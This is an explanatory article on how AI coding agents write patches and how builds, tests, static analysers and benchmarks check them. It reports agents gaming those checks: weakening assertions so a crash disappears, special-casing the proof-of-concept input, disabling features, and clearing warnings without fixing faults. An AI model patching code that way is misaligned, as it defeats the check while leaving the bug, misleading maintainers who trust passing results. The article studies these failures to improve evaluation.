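# How reliably AI agents write and check software patches

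## What a software patch is and how an agent writes one

A software *patch* is a set of added, removed and changed lines that turns one version of a program into another. Programmers write patches to fix bugs, close security flaws and add features. On most projects, tools build the changed code and run tests on it, and then the maintainers, the people responsible for the project, read the patch and either merge it into the program or send it back. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write patches too, working as *agents*. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, edit code and run commands, so it can try a change, see what happens and try again.

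How much trust such a patch deserves depends partly on the model and partly on how the patch is checked. A program that compiles may still do the wrong thing, and one that passes its tests may do so in a case no test covers. The invented bug below is much easier than the ones agents handle in practice, but it can illustrate all the usual checks and how each can miss something.

### A bug in a shopping basket

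Suppose a small shop program, written in the language C, keeps the prices of a customer's items in a row of ten numbered slots. All ten start at zero. This function adds up the prices:

```c
int total(const int *price, int count)
{
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= count; i++)
        sum = sum + price[i];
    return sum;
}
```

Here `price` is the row of slots and `count` is the number of items in the basket. The `for` line repeats the line below it, adding one to `i` each time, as long as `i` is no greater than `count`. C numbers slots from zero, so two items fill slots 0 and 1, and the loop should stop after slot 1, but it continues to slot 2. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. It can go unnoticed for years because slot 2 normally holds a zero, and adding zero changes nothing. The error shows only when the basket is full, because the loop then reads an eleventh slot that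 does not exist and adds whatever number is in that part of the computer's memory. In a program that handles passwords or keys, the same mistake could leak them.

A customer reports that ten items at 2 each came to 4,217, and attaches the basket. That basket is a *proof of concept*, an input that triggers the reported crash or security flaw. To detect the fault every time, developers run these inputs under a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops a C program as soon as it accesses memory out of bounds and prints the line where it happened.

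The agent receives the report and a copy of the project. It consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions, limits and stopping rule. The model only produces text; when that text requests an action, the harness carries it out and adds the result to what the model reads next. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such systems, which vary greatly in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program, has about 100 lines of code that implement a loop, a single tool (the command line) and caps on cost and number of steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers its model 43 tools. The loop typically ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches its limit.

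The agent begins with *localisation*, finding the files, functions or lines that must change. It searches the project for the word "total", finds it in three files, and opens the one named in the memory checker's output. Searches are often about this simple. All eleven harnesses rely on text search and file patterns, and none looks up code by similarity of meaning.

In this case the program stops on or next to the line that needs attention. Real bugs are often harder to locate. *PatchAgent* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in WASM3, a program that runs WebAssembly code, where the memory checker stopped the program in a function that used a bad address. A different function, which did not appear in the crash report, had computed that address without checking that it fell inside its table. The human expert traced the address back to that function and added the check there. A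 basic agent added its check in the function where the program had stopped.

### The edit, the checks and the second attempt

The agent now edits the loop. Programmers display an edit as a *diff*, in which a minus sign marks a removed line, a plus sign marks an added one, and the unmarked lines show where the change belongs:

```diff
     int sum = 0;
-    for (int i = 0; i <= count; i++)
+    for (int i = 0; i < count - 1; i++)
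         sum = sum + price[i];
```

This edit is wrong, and the mistake will be familiar to human programmers. The last slot to read is number `count - 1`, and a loop like this usually uses a "less than" sign, but combining the two makes the loop stop one slot too early.

The patch then goes through a series of *checks*, which are automatic procedures that accept or reject a patch. The first is the build, which compiles the program into a form the machine can run and would fail on a misspelt name or a missing bracket. This patch passes. Next comes *static analysis*, which examines code for faults without running it. The analyser finds nothing here. If it looks at this function alone, it would have found nothing in the original either, because a C function receives only the address where the row of slots begins, not the row's length.

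Then come the tests, small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the answers with the expected ones. The project already has a test with two items priced 4 and 3. It passed before the patch, thanks to the zero in slot 2. Now the harness sends back this:

```
test_two_items: FAILED (expected 7, got 4)
```

Tests like this one, which passed before the patch and should still pass after it, are *regression tests*. The proof of concept has stopped crashing because the loop no longer reads outside the row, but a full basket now comes to 18 instead of 20. A check that looked only for the crash would have accepted the patch.

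With the failure message in view, the model revises its edit:

```diff
-    for (int i = 0; i <= count; i++)
+    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
```

Everything passes, and the agent has gone through one *refinement round*, in which a failed patch and the report of its failure go back to the model, which revises the patch. Systems differ in what they send back. *ContraFix* (2026), which repairs security flaws, checks each patch with the build, the proof of concept (plus any variants that cause the same crash) and the regression tests. If a patch fails, the system restores a clean copy of the code and gives the next round the exact diff and the error output. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) define a repair loop as any such cycle of generating, validating and repairing that ends with a valid result or at a preset limit. They find that most of the benefit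 comes in the first three or four rounds.

Instead of revising a failed patch, the system could discard it and ask the model for a new, independent one, which is called *resampling*. This loses the failure message and whatever was right in the first attempt, but it also gets rid of a mistaken idea that the model might otherwise keep through its revisions.

The *repair rate* is the probability that a refinement round makes incorrect code correct, and the *damage rate* is the probability that it makes correct code incorrect. Correct code sometimes goes through another round, for example when a faulty check rejects it. A model that responded by changing `i < count` back to `i <= count` would have damaged the code.

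### Which tests score a patch

The agent worked with the tests already in the project. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading, usually keeps other tests hidden from the agent. The best-known benchmark for this kind of work is *SWE-bench* (2023), built from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. *SWE-bench* started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are patches proposed to a project, and kept those that had been merged, had resolved a reported issue and had changed the project's tests. It then kept only those with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

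Such a test is called a *fail-to-pass test*. In the shop example, the maintainers might fix the loop themselves and add a test with ten items at 2 each, run under the memory checker. The test fails on the old code and gives 20 on the repaired code. Tests that maintainers add with their own fix are called the *developer's tests*. A benchmark drawn from a project's history takes its fail-to-pass tests from these.

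Regression tests make up the rest of the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model sees the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and solves the task only if every test of both kinds passes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after engineers screened the original benchmark. Its documentation labels the two kinds of test FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS.

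Security benchmarks often use a proof of concept in place of SWE-bench's fail-to-pass test. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, use both. Their pipeline builds the patched program, runs the proof of concept ten times because some crashes appear only on some runs, runs the regression tests, and finally runs the developer's test. The proof of concept shows only whether a known input still causes the crash. The developer's test checks whether the program handles inputs close to the bug as its developers intended.

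Benchmarks also include a *reference patch*, a fix that is assumed to be correct. It is usually the maintainers' own fix, which can be wrong. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the official fixes for a set of security flaws in C and C++ programs. They found that some fixes did not remove the cause of the flaw and that many included unrelated changes. They dropped the tasks with inadequate fixes and removed the unrelated changes from the rest.

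### A ladder of checks

A *plausible patch* compiles and passes the available tests. A *correct patch* removes the cause of the bug and leaves intended behaviour unchanged. The table lists these and the other stages a patch can reach, each with an example edit to `total` that reaches that stage but no later one.

| Rung | What it establishes | An edit that stops here |
|---|---|---|
| The patch applies | The lines it changes are where it expects them | `i < cuont`, a misspelt name, which does not compile |
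| It compiles | The text is valid C | The right loop, but `int sum;` for `int sum = 0;`, so that the analyser reports a variable used before it has a value |
| The analyser is silent | The code has no fault that this analyser can detect | `i < count - 1`, the agent's first attempt |
| It is plausible | The available tests pass | `i <= count && i < 10` |
| It is correct | The cause is gone and nothing else has changed for the worse | `i < count`, in the middle of forty lines of needless reformatting |
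| Maintainers accept it | The change becomes part of the project | `i < count` and nothing else |

The plausible edit in the fourth row stops the loop from going past the tenth slot. A full basket now comes to 20, a basket of two comes to 7, and the memory checker reports no errors. But the loop still reads one slot too many whenever the basket is not full. If another part of the program removes an item by lowering the count and leaves the old price in its slot, the customer pays for an item they have put back. No test covers that case. The edit fixes the symptom in the bug report but not the cause, as wrong patches that pass the tests usually do. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes another repair system for security flaws, gives the same warning about plausible patches in general, with the example of a patch that removes a critical function.

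For most purposes a patch needs to pass every check, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing the next. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. But a good patch can also fail a check. Analysers raise false alarms, and maintainers knowingly merge code that triggers them. Tests can be wrong too. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests load a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. An agent that keeps revising until every check passes may therefore be changing correct code.

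### Repair before language models

Researchers were generating patches automatically long before language models could write code. In *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009), Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues described GenProg, a system that made many copies of a faulty program and randomly altered them by deleting a statement, inserting one copied from elsewhere in the program, or swapping two. It scored each variant by the tests it passed, recombined the better ones, and stopped when one passed them all. It used the same two kinds of test as today, calling them "negative" (failing at the start) and "positive" (passing at the start). In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, at $7.32 per success. Qi, Long and colleagues checked those patches in *An Analysis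 of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55 reported repairs, no patch even gave the right output on the test inputs, because some of the acceptance scripts checked only that the program had exited without an error code. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did give the right output, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality, and it found correct patches for 3 of the bugs. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) uses the field's term for patches like GenProg's, *overfitting*, which means that they pass an incomplete set of tests but don't fix the bug in general.

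Language models were first used in the same way. *The Art of Repair* (Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) describes many systems that had a model write hundreds or even thousands of patches per bug and left developers to sort through those that passed validation. Models that could follow instructions made it practical to run a patch, return the failed test or compiler error, and ask for a revision. Yu and colleagues argue that separating generation from validation wastes information about partly right patches and why they failed, which could improve the next attempt. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, describes the resulting agents, which search, edit, run tests, read logs and change their approach. Other systems take a model through fixed stages of localisation, repair and validation, and many of the best combine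 the two designs. These systems still usually stop when the available checks pass. Le and colleagues list ways an agent can pass them without a real repair: cutting off the path that leads to the crash, writing an exception for the one input in the proof of concept, or disabling the feature, much as GenProg did.

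## What compiling a patch does and does not show

In C, C++ and Rust, the *compiler* translates source files into machine instructions, and the *linker* then joins the results, along with any libraries the program uses, into one program. The compiler checks that the code is grammatical, that every variable and function has a declaration, that values have the types the surrounding code expects, and that each call passes the right number of arguments. The linker checks that some file or library supplies each function that another file calls. In C, the linker matches functions by name alone. If a patch gives `total` a third parameter and another file still contains an old declaration with two, the build can pass, and the call goes wrong when the program runs. In C++, the link would fail because the compiler includes the parameter types in the name the linker uses.

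None of these checks concerns what the program is for. Suppose the shop from the previous section accepts discount codes, and a customer with 10 percent off a basket of 20 pays 10 instead of 18, because the program subtracts the percentage as if it were money. An agent proposes this:

```diff
 int after_discount(int sum, int percent)
 {
-    return sum - percent;
+    return sum * (1 - percent / 100);
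 }
```

The brackets match, every name is declared, and the function still takes two whole numbers and returns one. The patch compiles without a warning. But C drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so `10 / 100` is 0 and a customer with a 10 percent discount on 20 now pays the full 20. Writing `sum * (100 - percent) / 100` would have given 18. The compiler has no information about what a discount should do, so it accepts both versions.

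### C, Rust and Python

The same formula compiles in Rust and gives the same wrong answer. In Python it happens to be right, because Python's `/` keeps the fraction. The languages differ more in which mistakes come to light before the program runs:

| Mistake in a patch | C | Rust | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | Build fails | Build fails | File fails to load |
| Misspelt variable name | Build fails | Build fails | Error when that line runs |
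| Loop that reads one slot too many | Compiles, reads stray memory | Compiles, stops with an error when it runs | Stops with an error when it runs |
| Reference to text that the program has since moved | Compiles, reads the wrong text | Build fails | Does not normally arise, because Python copies the text |
| Wrong formula | Compiles | Compiles | Loads |

The fourth row is Rust's speciality. In Rust, code may read a value through several references or change it through a single one, but not both over the same stretch of the program. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model-written function that removes the header from a message and formats the rest for a log. The function sets `tag` to refer to the header, deletes the header from the message, and then checks whether `tag` begins with "HIGH". The Rust compiler rejects this because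 the code changes the message while `tag` still refers to part of it. The repaired version makes `tag` a separate copy. A C programmer would probably write `tag` as a pointer to the start of the message, which would compile. After the program moved the body forward to fill the gap, it would look for "HIGH" at the start of the body instead of in the header.

A successful build rules out more errors in a Rust patch than in a C patch because Rust's compiler enforces stricter rules. Those rules also make it harder for models to write Rust code that compiles.

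Python projects often have no build step. The tasks in SWE-bench all come from Python projects, so the benchmark's tests also have to catch misspelt names that a C compiler would report, and they can do so only if they run the line containing the mistake.

### A gate and a source of messages

A harness can build each finished patch and discard the ones that don't compile. This doesn't improve any patch, but it saves maintainers from reviewing the ones that fail. A harness can also let the agent run the build while it works and use the compiler errors in its next round of refinement.

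Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, tested the effect of compiler error messages on 16 models that wrote C programs for 699 tasks. The models had from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. In the baseline, each model had one attempt per task. In the agent version, the system sent a program that failed to compile back to the model with the compiler's error message, and stopped when a program compiled or after five attempts. The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. The largest model, Llama 3.3, went from 92.0% to 99.9%. Some of the increase must come from having five attempts instead of one, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the messages.

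Correctness improved less than the compile rate did. The researchers read every model's program for three of the tasks, 48 written without the compiler and 48 with it. Without the compiler, 26 of the 48 failed to compile, crashed or did not attempt the task, compared with 14 with it. The number of correct programs rose only from 12 to 16, and the rest of the gain came from programs that ran but did only part of the job. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the pattern is what one would expect from a loop that stops as soon as the program compiles.

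Fixing compiler errors can also slightly improve a program's logic. In *HELIOS* (2026), a system that reconstructs source code from compiled programs, compiler feedback raised the share of GPT-4.1 Mini's output that compiled from 89.6% to 96.5%, and the share that worked correctly from 50.3% to 55.9%. According to the paper, a missing declaration or mismatched type often makes the model reconsider the surrounding code. Even with feedback, about four in ten programs compiled but did not work.

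If a model writes a whole file before the first build, an early mistake can spread into later lines, and the compiler then reports all the errors at once. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues built a tool that fills the gaps in an unfinished Rust program with placeholders, so that the ordinary compiler can check it while the model is still writing. In most of the combinations of model and task they tried, this led to fewer compiler errors and more working programs than feedback on finished code did.

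### Where incorrect patches fail in LLVM-Bench

In *LLVM-Bench*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded the check at which each incorrect patch failed. Their 423 tasks come from LLVM, the compiler software that many programming languages use, so the program being repaired is itself a compiler. LLVM has about 50 million lines of code, compared with about 0.9 million in the largest SWE-bench project.

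They used four models: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok Code Fast 1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Plus. Each worked in nine arrangements. In six of these, the model received some code retrieved from the project and wrote a patch in one go, with no tools. In the other three it worked as an agent, in the harnesses SWE-agent, Trae-agent and Live-SWE-agent, with at most 50 turns. The funnel pools the incorrect patches from all 36 combinations:

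| Where the patch stopped | Share of all incorrect patches |
|---|---|
| It does not apply to the code | 64.23% |
| It applies but does not compile | 17.89% |
| It compiles but changes the wrong file | 9.96% |
| It changes the right file but the wrong lines | 7.39% |
| It changes the right lines but fails the tests | 0.53% |

The published figures are 35.77% for incorrect patches that apply and 17.88% for those that also compile. The first two rows follow from these by subtraction. The 17.88% must be a share of all incorrect patches, because the last three rows add up to exactly that figure, although Tian and colleagues describe it as a share of the patches that apply. The "right" files and lines are those that the reference patch changes.

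More than four in five incorrect patches therefore failed before any test could run. Two thirds of the combinations involved no agent, so this doesn't show that agents are unable to write code that compiles in a large project. Including correct patches, 22.4% of the agents' patches built, compared with 14.5% of those written in one go. The agents may not have been able to build LLVM while they worked, since Tian and colleagues don't say that they could and recommend build feedback as future work. Only 37.0% of the agents' patches applied, which is low for systems that edit the files directly, and some runs may have used up their 50 turns without leaving a usable patch. The best combination, SWE-agent with Grok Code Fast 1, solved 10.87% of the tasks.

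Tian and colleagues then used the compiler to filter patches. For each task, they collected the patches from all 12 combinations of agent and model, discarded those that did not apply or build, removed duplicates, and had a model choose from the rest. A patch picked at random from the 12 built in 24.11% of tasks and solved 7.33%. The patch chosen after filtering built in 87.47% of tasks and solved 21.99%. The success rate tripled almost entirely because more patches built. Among the patches that built, the share that solved the task was about 30% for random picks and about 25% after filtering.

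### Agents that can build LLVM while they work

In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026), Xu, Zhou and colleagues gave agents a working LLVM development environment and told them to check their own changes. Each of the 19 tasks was to implement a small optimisation, a rule by which the compiler replaces a short sequence of instructions with a more efficient one that has the same effect. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, using four models in total, tried each task three times with each model. Of the 228 resulting patches, 227 compiled. The other contained undeclared names, and the agent had submitted it without validating it.

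Both studies tested Gemini 3 Flash. All 57 of its patches compiled in this study, compared with between 6.86% and 23.40% in LLVM-Bench, depending on the agent. The build probably explains much of the difference, but the tasks in this study were also smaller. The maintainers' own patches added about 23 lines on average in this study and changed about 130 in LLVM-Bench.

Almost all the patches compiled, but only 18% to 28% of runs, depending on the model, passed the tests that the maintainers had written for the optimisation. Xu and colleagues considered those tests unreliable, so they generated up to 1,000 variants of the test programs per task. They checked the results with Alive2, a tool that tries to prove that the rewritten code behaves like the original, and with an estimate of how fast the new code would run. On two of the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed the original tests in two of its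 three runs but failed the new ones in all three. The original tests compare the compiler's output with an expected text, and in one task they also rejected a rewrite that was correct and faster than the maintainers' own.

The most common fault was a rule that was too narrow. In one issue, a program shifts the binary number 100 (4) to the right by `x` places and keeps only the last digit. The result is 1 exactly when `x` is 2, so a comparison can replace both steps. The maintainers' patch covers every power of two, and also numbers such as 15, whose binary digits are all ones. The patch from Codex CLI compiles and handles the example in the issue, but it leaves out the all-ones numbers and one of the two kinds of right shift. Other patches added a rule that undid an existing one, so LLVM applied the two in turn forever. Building LLVM does not reveal this, because the loop starts only when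 the finished compiler processes a program to which both rules apply.

*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for fixing bugs that make LLVM crash or produce wrong code. Its tools build LLVM, reproduce the bug, pause the program to inspect its values, and run the tests. On 229 recent bugs, the paper's own agent passed all the tests for 51.5% with its best model, GPT-5, and for 24.9% on average over five models. DeepSeek V3.2 in a general-purpose agent passed on 38.9% of bugs with the harness's additions and 24.0% without them. The version without them still had a command line and LLVM's own programs, so the difference measures the value of a ready-made way to reproduce the bug, build and test, not just of having a compiler.

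These rates are much higher than those in LLVM-Bench, but the bugs were easier, with an average fix of 18.5 changed lines. The agent also failed for different reasons, mostly because it ran out of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) or reached its limit of 25 edits or 25 test runs.

An active LLVM maintainer then reviewed every patch that had passed. More than 60% of those from the agent with GPT-5 were invalid, so the agent properly fixed 20.1% of the bugs. Some patches altered an *assertion*, a line that deliberately stops the program when a condition that should always hold is false. The bug report describes a crash at that line. If a patch weakens the condition, or makes the function return before reaching the assertion, LLVM builds and the crash is gone, but the underlying fault remains.

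### Telling the agent how to build the project

In the LLVM studies the models, tasks and harnesses all differ, so they can't show how much the build itself contributes. Le and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on their security benchmark, which has 112 bugs from 84 projects. They used Claude Sonnet 4.0 in the open-source harness OpenCode, and ran the whole set twice. In one run, the prompt contained the scripts that the evaluation itself uses to build the project and run its regression tests. In the other, the agent had to work out from the project's files how to do both. The table gives the share of bugs for which the patch stopped the crash, and the share for which it passed the developer's tests:

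| Language (bugs) | Crash stopped, without → with instructions | Developer's tests passed, without → with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| C/C++ (25) | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
| Rust (25) | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| Go (62) | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |

Nearly all Rust projects build with `cargo build` and nearly all Go projects with `go build`, so an agent can guess the command. C and C++ projects use a variety of build systems, hand-written files and scripts, often with options explained only in the project's own documentation. An agent that can't get the build to work has to submit its patch untested.

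The 20-point gap in C/C++ is five bugs out of 25, from one run in each condition, so chance could account for part of it. The scripts also ran the tests, so compilation alone may contribute less than the table suggests. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets for this kind of work and found that none came with a measurement of how much such instructions change its scores.

Other evidence on whether feedback helps is mixed. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of crashes in the Linux kernel, which is written mostly in C, reports that telling agents whether their patch had stopped the crash improved the rate at which they resolved crashes by 29%. On SWE-bench, *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, 2026) found that forbidding the commercial agents Claude Code and Codex to run any code lowered the share of solved tasks by only 1.25 percentage points, a difference that could be due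 to chance. These agents normally ran tests 8.8 times per task. The projects in SWE-bench have little or nothing to compile, and running code apparently seldom changes whether a strong model solves a task there.

For C and C++, a score from a harness without a working build probably understates what the model could do with one, because it counts as failures patches with a missing declaration or a wrong type, which the model could often have corrected after one failed build. The 10.87% in LLVM-Bench may well be such a score, and readers should not compare it directly with results from harnesses that compile as they go. The size of the gap depends on what the benchmark counts as success. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, the agent stopped five more of the 25 C/C++ crashes with the instructions, but only two more of its patches passed the developer's tests.

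## Static analysis as feedback to the agent and as a judge of its patch

Like a compiler, static analysis examines code without running it, but it looks for mistakes that the language permits. A harness can show the resulting warnings to the model after each edit, give them to the model as a list of things to fix, or use them to accept or reject finished patches. An analyser that helps with one of these uses may do badly at another.

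### How an analyser works

Most analysers first turn the program into a *syntax tree*, a structure that records which expression belongs to which statement and which statement to which function. Some rules need only this tree. For example, C programmers sometimes type `if (count = 0)`, which sets `count` to zero, when they mean `if (count == 0)`, which compares the two. A rule that looks for a single equals sign inside a condition finds every such mistake, but it also flags the few places where the programmer intended the assignment.

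Other rules follow values through the program. The analyser builds a *control flow graph*, a map of the orders in which the statements can run, and works out which assignments could have supplied a variable's value at each point. This catches `int sum;` in the basket program, where the loop adds to `sum` before any line has given it a value. The same method can trace text that a customer types into an order form. If the text can reach an operating system command, a customer could run a command of their own.

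Type checking tests whether values fit the code around them. C and Rust compilers do this during the build. In Python a variable can hold a number on one line and text on the next, so programmers use a separate tool such as mypy, which infers types from assignments and any type annotations in the code.

Analysers go by different names depending on which rules they emphasise, though many tools mix them:

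| Tool | A fault it can catch | A fault it misses | A typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linter (Pylint, Clippy) | A variable that the code sets and never uses | A wrong discount formula | An argument that a function ignores on purpose |
| Type checker (mypy) | Adding a price stored as text to a number | Subtracting a percentage as if it were money, since both are numbers | A missing value that cannot occur in practice |
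| Security scanner (Bandit, Semgrep) | A customer's name inside an operating-system command | A page that shows one customer another's orders | A command built only from fixed text |

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no procedure can settle any non-trivial question about behaviour for all programs, so analysers approximate, and their designers choose which way to err. Suppose a tool follows the calls to `total` and finds that the row of prices has ten slots, but cannot work out how large `count` may get. If it warns whenever it can't rule out a read past the end, it catches the original bug but also flags the repaired loop, `i < count`, because it can't establish that `count` stays at ten or below. If it warns only when it can prove a bad read, it warns about neither loop.

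A tool also misses any fault for which it has no rule. Analysers depend on checkers that experts write, each for some pattern of defect (*CheckerBench*, 2026). Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects and ran nine free tools on them with standard settings. Together the tools found 8. The Rust build caught six of these, mostly as compile errors. Most of the other defects broke project-specific rules, such as which module may import which, and no free tool includes those rules. The tools raised no warnings on the changed lines of five further pull requests without defects, but five is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

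### Warnings after each edit

Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, measured what analyser messages add to a repair agent at Meta, the company that owns Facebook. The agent uses Meta's Llama models to fix failing tests. When an analyser finds errors after an edit, the harness adds its output to what the model reads next and tells the model to review the change. The researchers tried four configurations on 123 real test failures from Meta's code, which covered 15 programming languages:

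| Feedback during the run | Solved in one run | Solved in at least one of five runs | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 46.3% | 6.8 |
| Static analysis | 34.1% | 49.0% | 8.4 |
| Test output | 43.9% | 61.0% | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3% | 58.5% | 11.8 |

In one run, static analysis led to seven extra repairs and test output to nineteen. That is unsurprising, because a task counted as solved when the failing test passed, and the test output relates directly to that. Using both gave two fewer repairs than test output alone, which could easily be chance. The paper justifies keeping the analysers in the combined version by citing a fall in the error rate during runs from 1.0% to 0.2%, which is also a small difference on this many tasks.

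The gain from static analysis alone shrank from 5.6 points to 2.7 with five independent runs per task. The model would probably avoid some of the mistakes that an analyser reports if it started the task again from scratch.

The paper gives 11.8 iterations as an average in one place and a median in another. An iteration is any single step, such as opening a file or making an edit, so the agent did not go through twelve refinement rounds per bug.

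Meta put the version with both kinds of feedback into production. From February to April 2025 it published 1,589 fixes for review. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405 into the main code, which is 25.5% of all the fixes and 31.5% of those reviewed. Every published fix had already made the failing test pass, passed a language model's quality check, and cleared Meta's automatic build and test system. The merge rate doesn't directly measure how many patches were correct, because in a sample of 100 comments from engineers, 47 were about tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only intermittently.

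### Repairs that need no model

Some mistakes have one obvious repair, which an ordinary program can make. *RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) tested the open model StarCoder2 on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The model worked on 10,000 pairs of a Java method and its test, drawn from ten projects. Its refactored code compiled and passed the tests 68.4% of the time. A rule-based program then restored missing `import` lines, added missing brackets and corrected simple type mismatches in the failed code. This raised the pass rate to 80.3% without any further call to a model.

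This is often called "static repair", but no analyser sent messages to an agent. The rules repaired about 38% of the failures. In a sample of 300 failures that the researchers classified by hand, about 38% were also the kinds of mistake that such rules can address: incomplete code, broken syntax, wrong types and variables out of scope. A Java compiler would report most of them. The gain therefore depends on how many shallow mistakes the model makes, and a stronger model leaves fewer for the rules to fix. GPT-4o had a median pass rate of 80.8% across the projects with no repair step.

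The system put the remaining failures through up to ten refinement rounds, which brought the pass rate to 93.4%. In each round it compiled the code, ran the tests, and had GPT-4o explain the failure to StarCoder2. This second gain came from running the code and from a stronger model's diagnosis, so it provides little evidence about static analysis.

In *PAGENT*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) used static analysis to repair type errors in failed patches. They collected 114 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, that none of seven agents had solved, and classified 769 of the failed patches. Many of the patches mishandled the type of some value, for example when converting a table's columns from one library's number format to another's. PAGENT takes such a patch and follows its variables through the syntax trees and control flow graphs of the whole project. Where the code leaves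 a type unclear, a language model infers it. A model then rewrites the patch with the inferred types, and mypy checks the result. In one issue from Django, a Python web framework, PAGENT inferred that a value was a dictionary that might have no entry called "id", and the new patch returned nothing when that entry was missing.

PAGENT repaired 29 of 127 type-related failures, or 23%. Those failures come only from the three agents for which it repaired anything, so its rate across all seven agents must be lower. The paper is also inconsistent about the total, since its breakdown by agent lists only 44 type-related failures for those three. The count of repairs is more reliable, and the repairs raised the three agents' scores on the 300 tasks by 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points. The agents date from 2024 and solved about a third of the tasks at best. A current agent that already runs mypy and the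 tests might gain less.

### When the analyser has information that the model lacks

In the Meta, RefactorAssist and PAGENT studies, the model could in principle have found the fault by reading the code carefully. Some of the faults in Wynter's experiment were much harder to find that way. Three Claude models, working in Claude Code, tried to repair each of the 25 defective pull requests five times. In one condition, they were told only to review the change and fix any problems. In the other, they received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker set up with each project's own rules. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch.

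The share of runs that repaired the defects, compiled and kept the new feature rose from 26% to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 46% to 90% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 45% to 93% for Claude Fable 5.1. The gain depended heavily on the type of defect. These are the pooled results for the three models, before the check that the repaired code compiles:

| Defect | Repaired without findings | Repaired with findings |
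|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code, such as a renamed function with old calls left behind | 44 of 45 runs | 41 of 45 |
| Breaks a convention, such as no console output in service code | 52 of 120 | 118 of 120 |
| Breaks a structural rule, such as which layer may import which | 37 of 135 | 121 of 135 |

The models hardly needed help with the defects in the first row, and Haiku did worse when given the findings. One pull request left four calls to a function without a new argument, and the checker reported only one of them. In four runs out of five, Haiku corrected only that call. Without the findings, it corrected all four calls every time.

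Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, and the study gave the checker exactly the types of rule that the planted defects broke. Agents with the checker could also take a second session if findings remained. The figures are best read as an estimate of how much a complete and accurate set of project rules could help, and few projects have one.

### Warnings as the task

Fixing warnings can also be the agent's entire task. For *OmniCode*, Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a linter on 28 open-source repositories, removed trivial warnings such as those about extra spaces, and gave agents about nine warnings at a time to fix. An agent's score for a task is the number of warnings it resolved minus the number of new ones it caused, divided by the original number. The score can't fall below zero, and it is zero if any of the project's tests fail.

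In the harness SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average score of five models in all three languages:

| Language and linter | Tasks | Score | Tasks with a patch | Warnings resolved in those patches | New warnings per original warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, Pylint | 144 | 61.2% | 70.7% | 71.6% | 0.1 |
| C++, clang-tidy | 147 | 35.6% | 35.6% | 73.2% | 1.9 |
| Java, PMD | 124 | 27.3% | 75.0% | 78.5% | 5.0 |

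The last column is derived from the published ratios by subtraction. The agent resolved between 70% and 80% of the warnings in every language, so the gap in scores has other causes. One is the $2 limit on each task, which the model often reached before submitting anything, most of all in C++. The C++ score is also suspicious because it equals the share of tasks with a patch, which would mean that every submitted patch was perfect. The last two columns contradict that.

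The Java result is also odd because all five models, from the weakest to the strongest, left between 5.2 and 5.5 unresolved or new warnings per original one. Such similar figures from such different models suggest that part of the total comes from how the benchmark counts warnings, not from the agents' edits. PMD's rules may explain some of it. One says a method should have only one return statement, and another says a local variable should be marked as constant if it never changes. Ordinary Java code routinely breaks both, so almost any new code adds warnings, many of which have nothing to do with whether the program works.

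### Clearing a warning without removing the fault

Suppose a strict analyser warns that the original loop in `total` may read past the tenth slot. The edit `i <= count && i < 10`, which fixed the symptom in the bug report but not its cause, also clears the warning.

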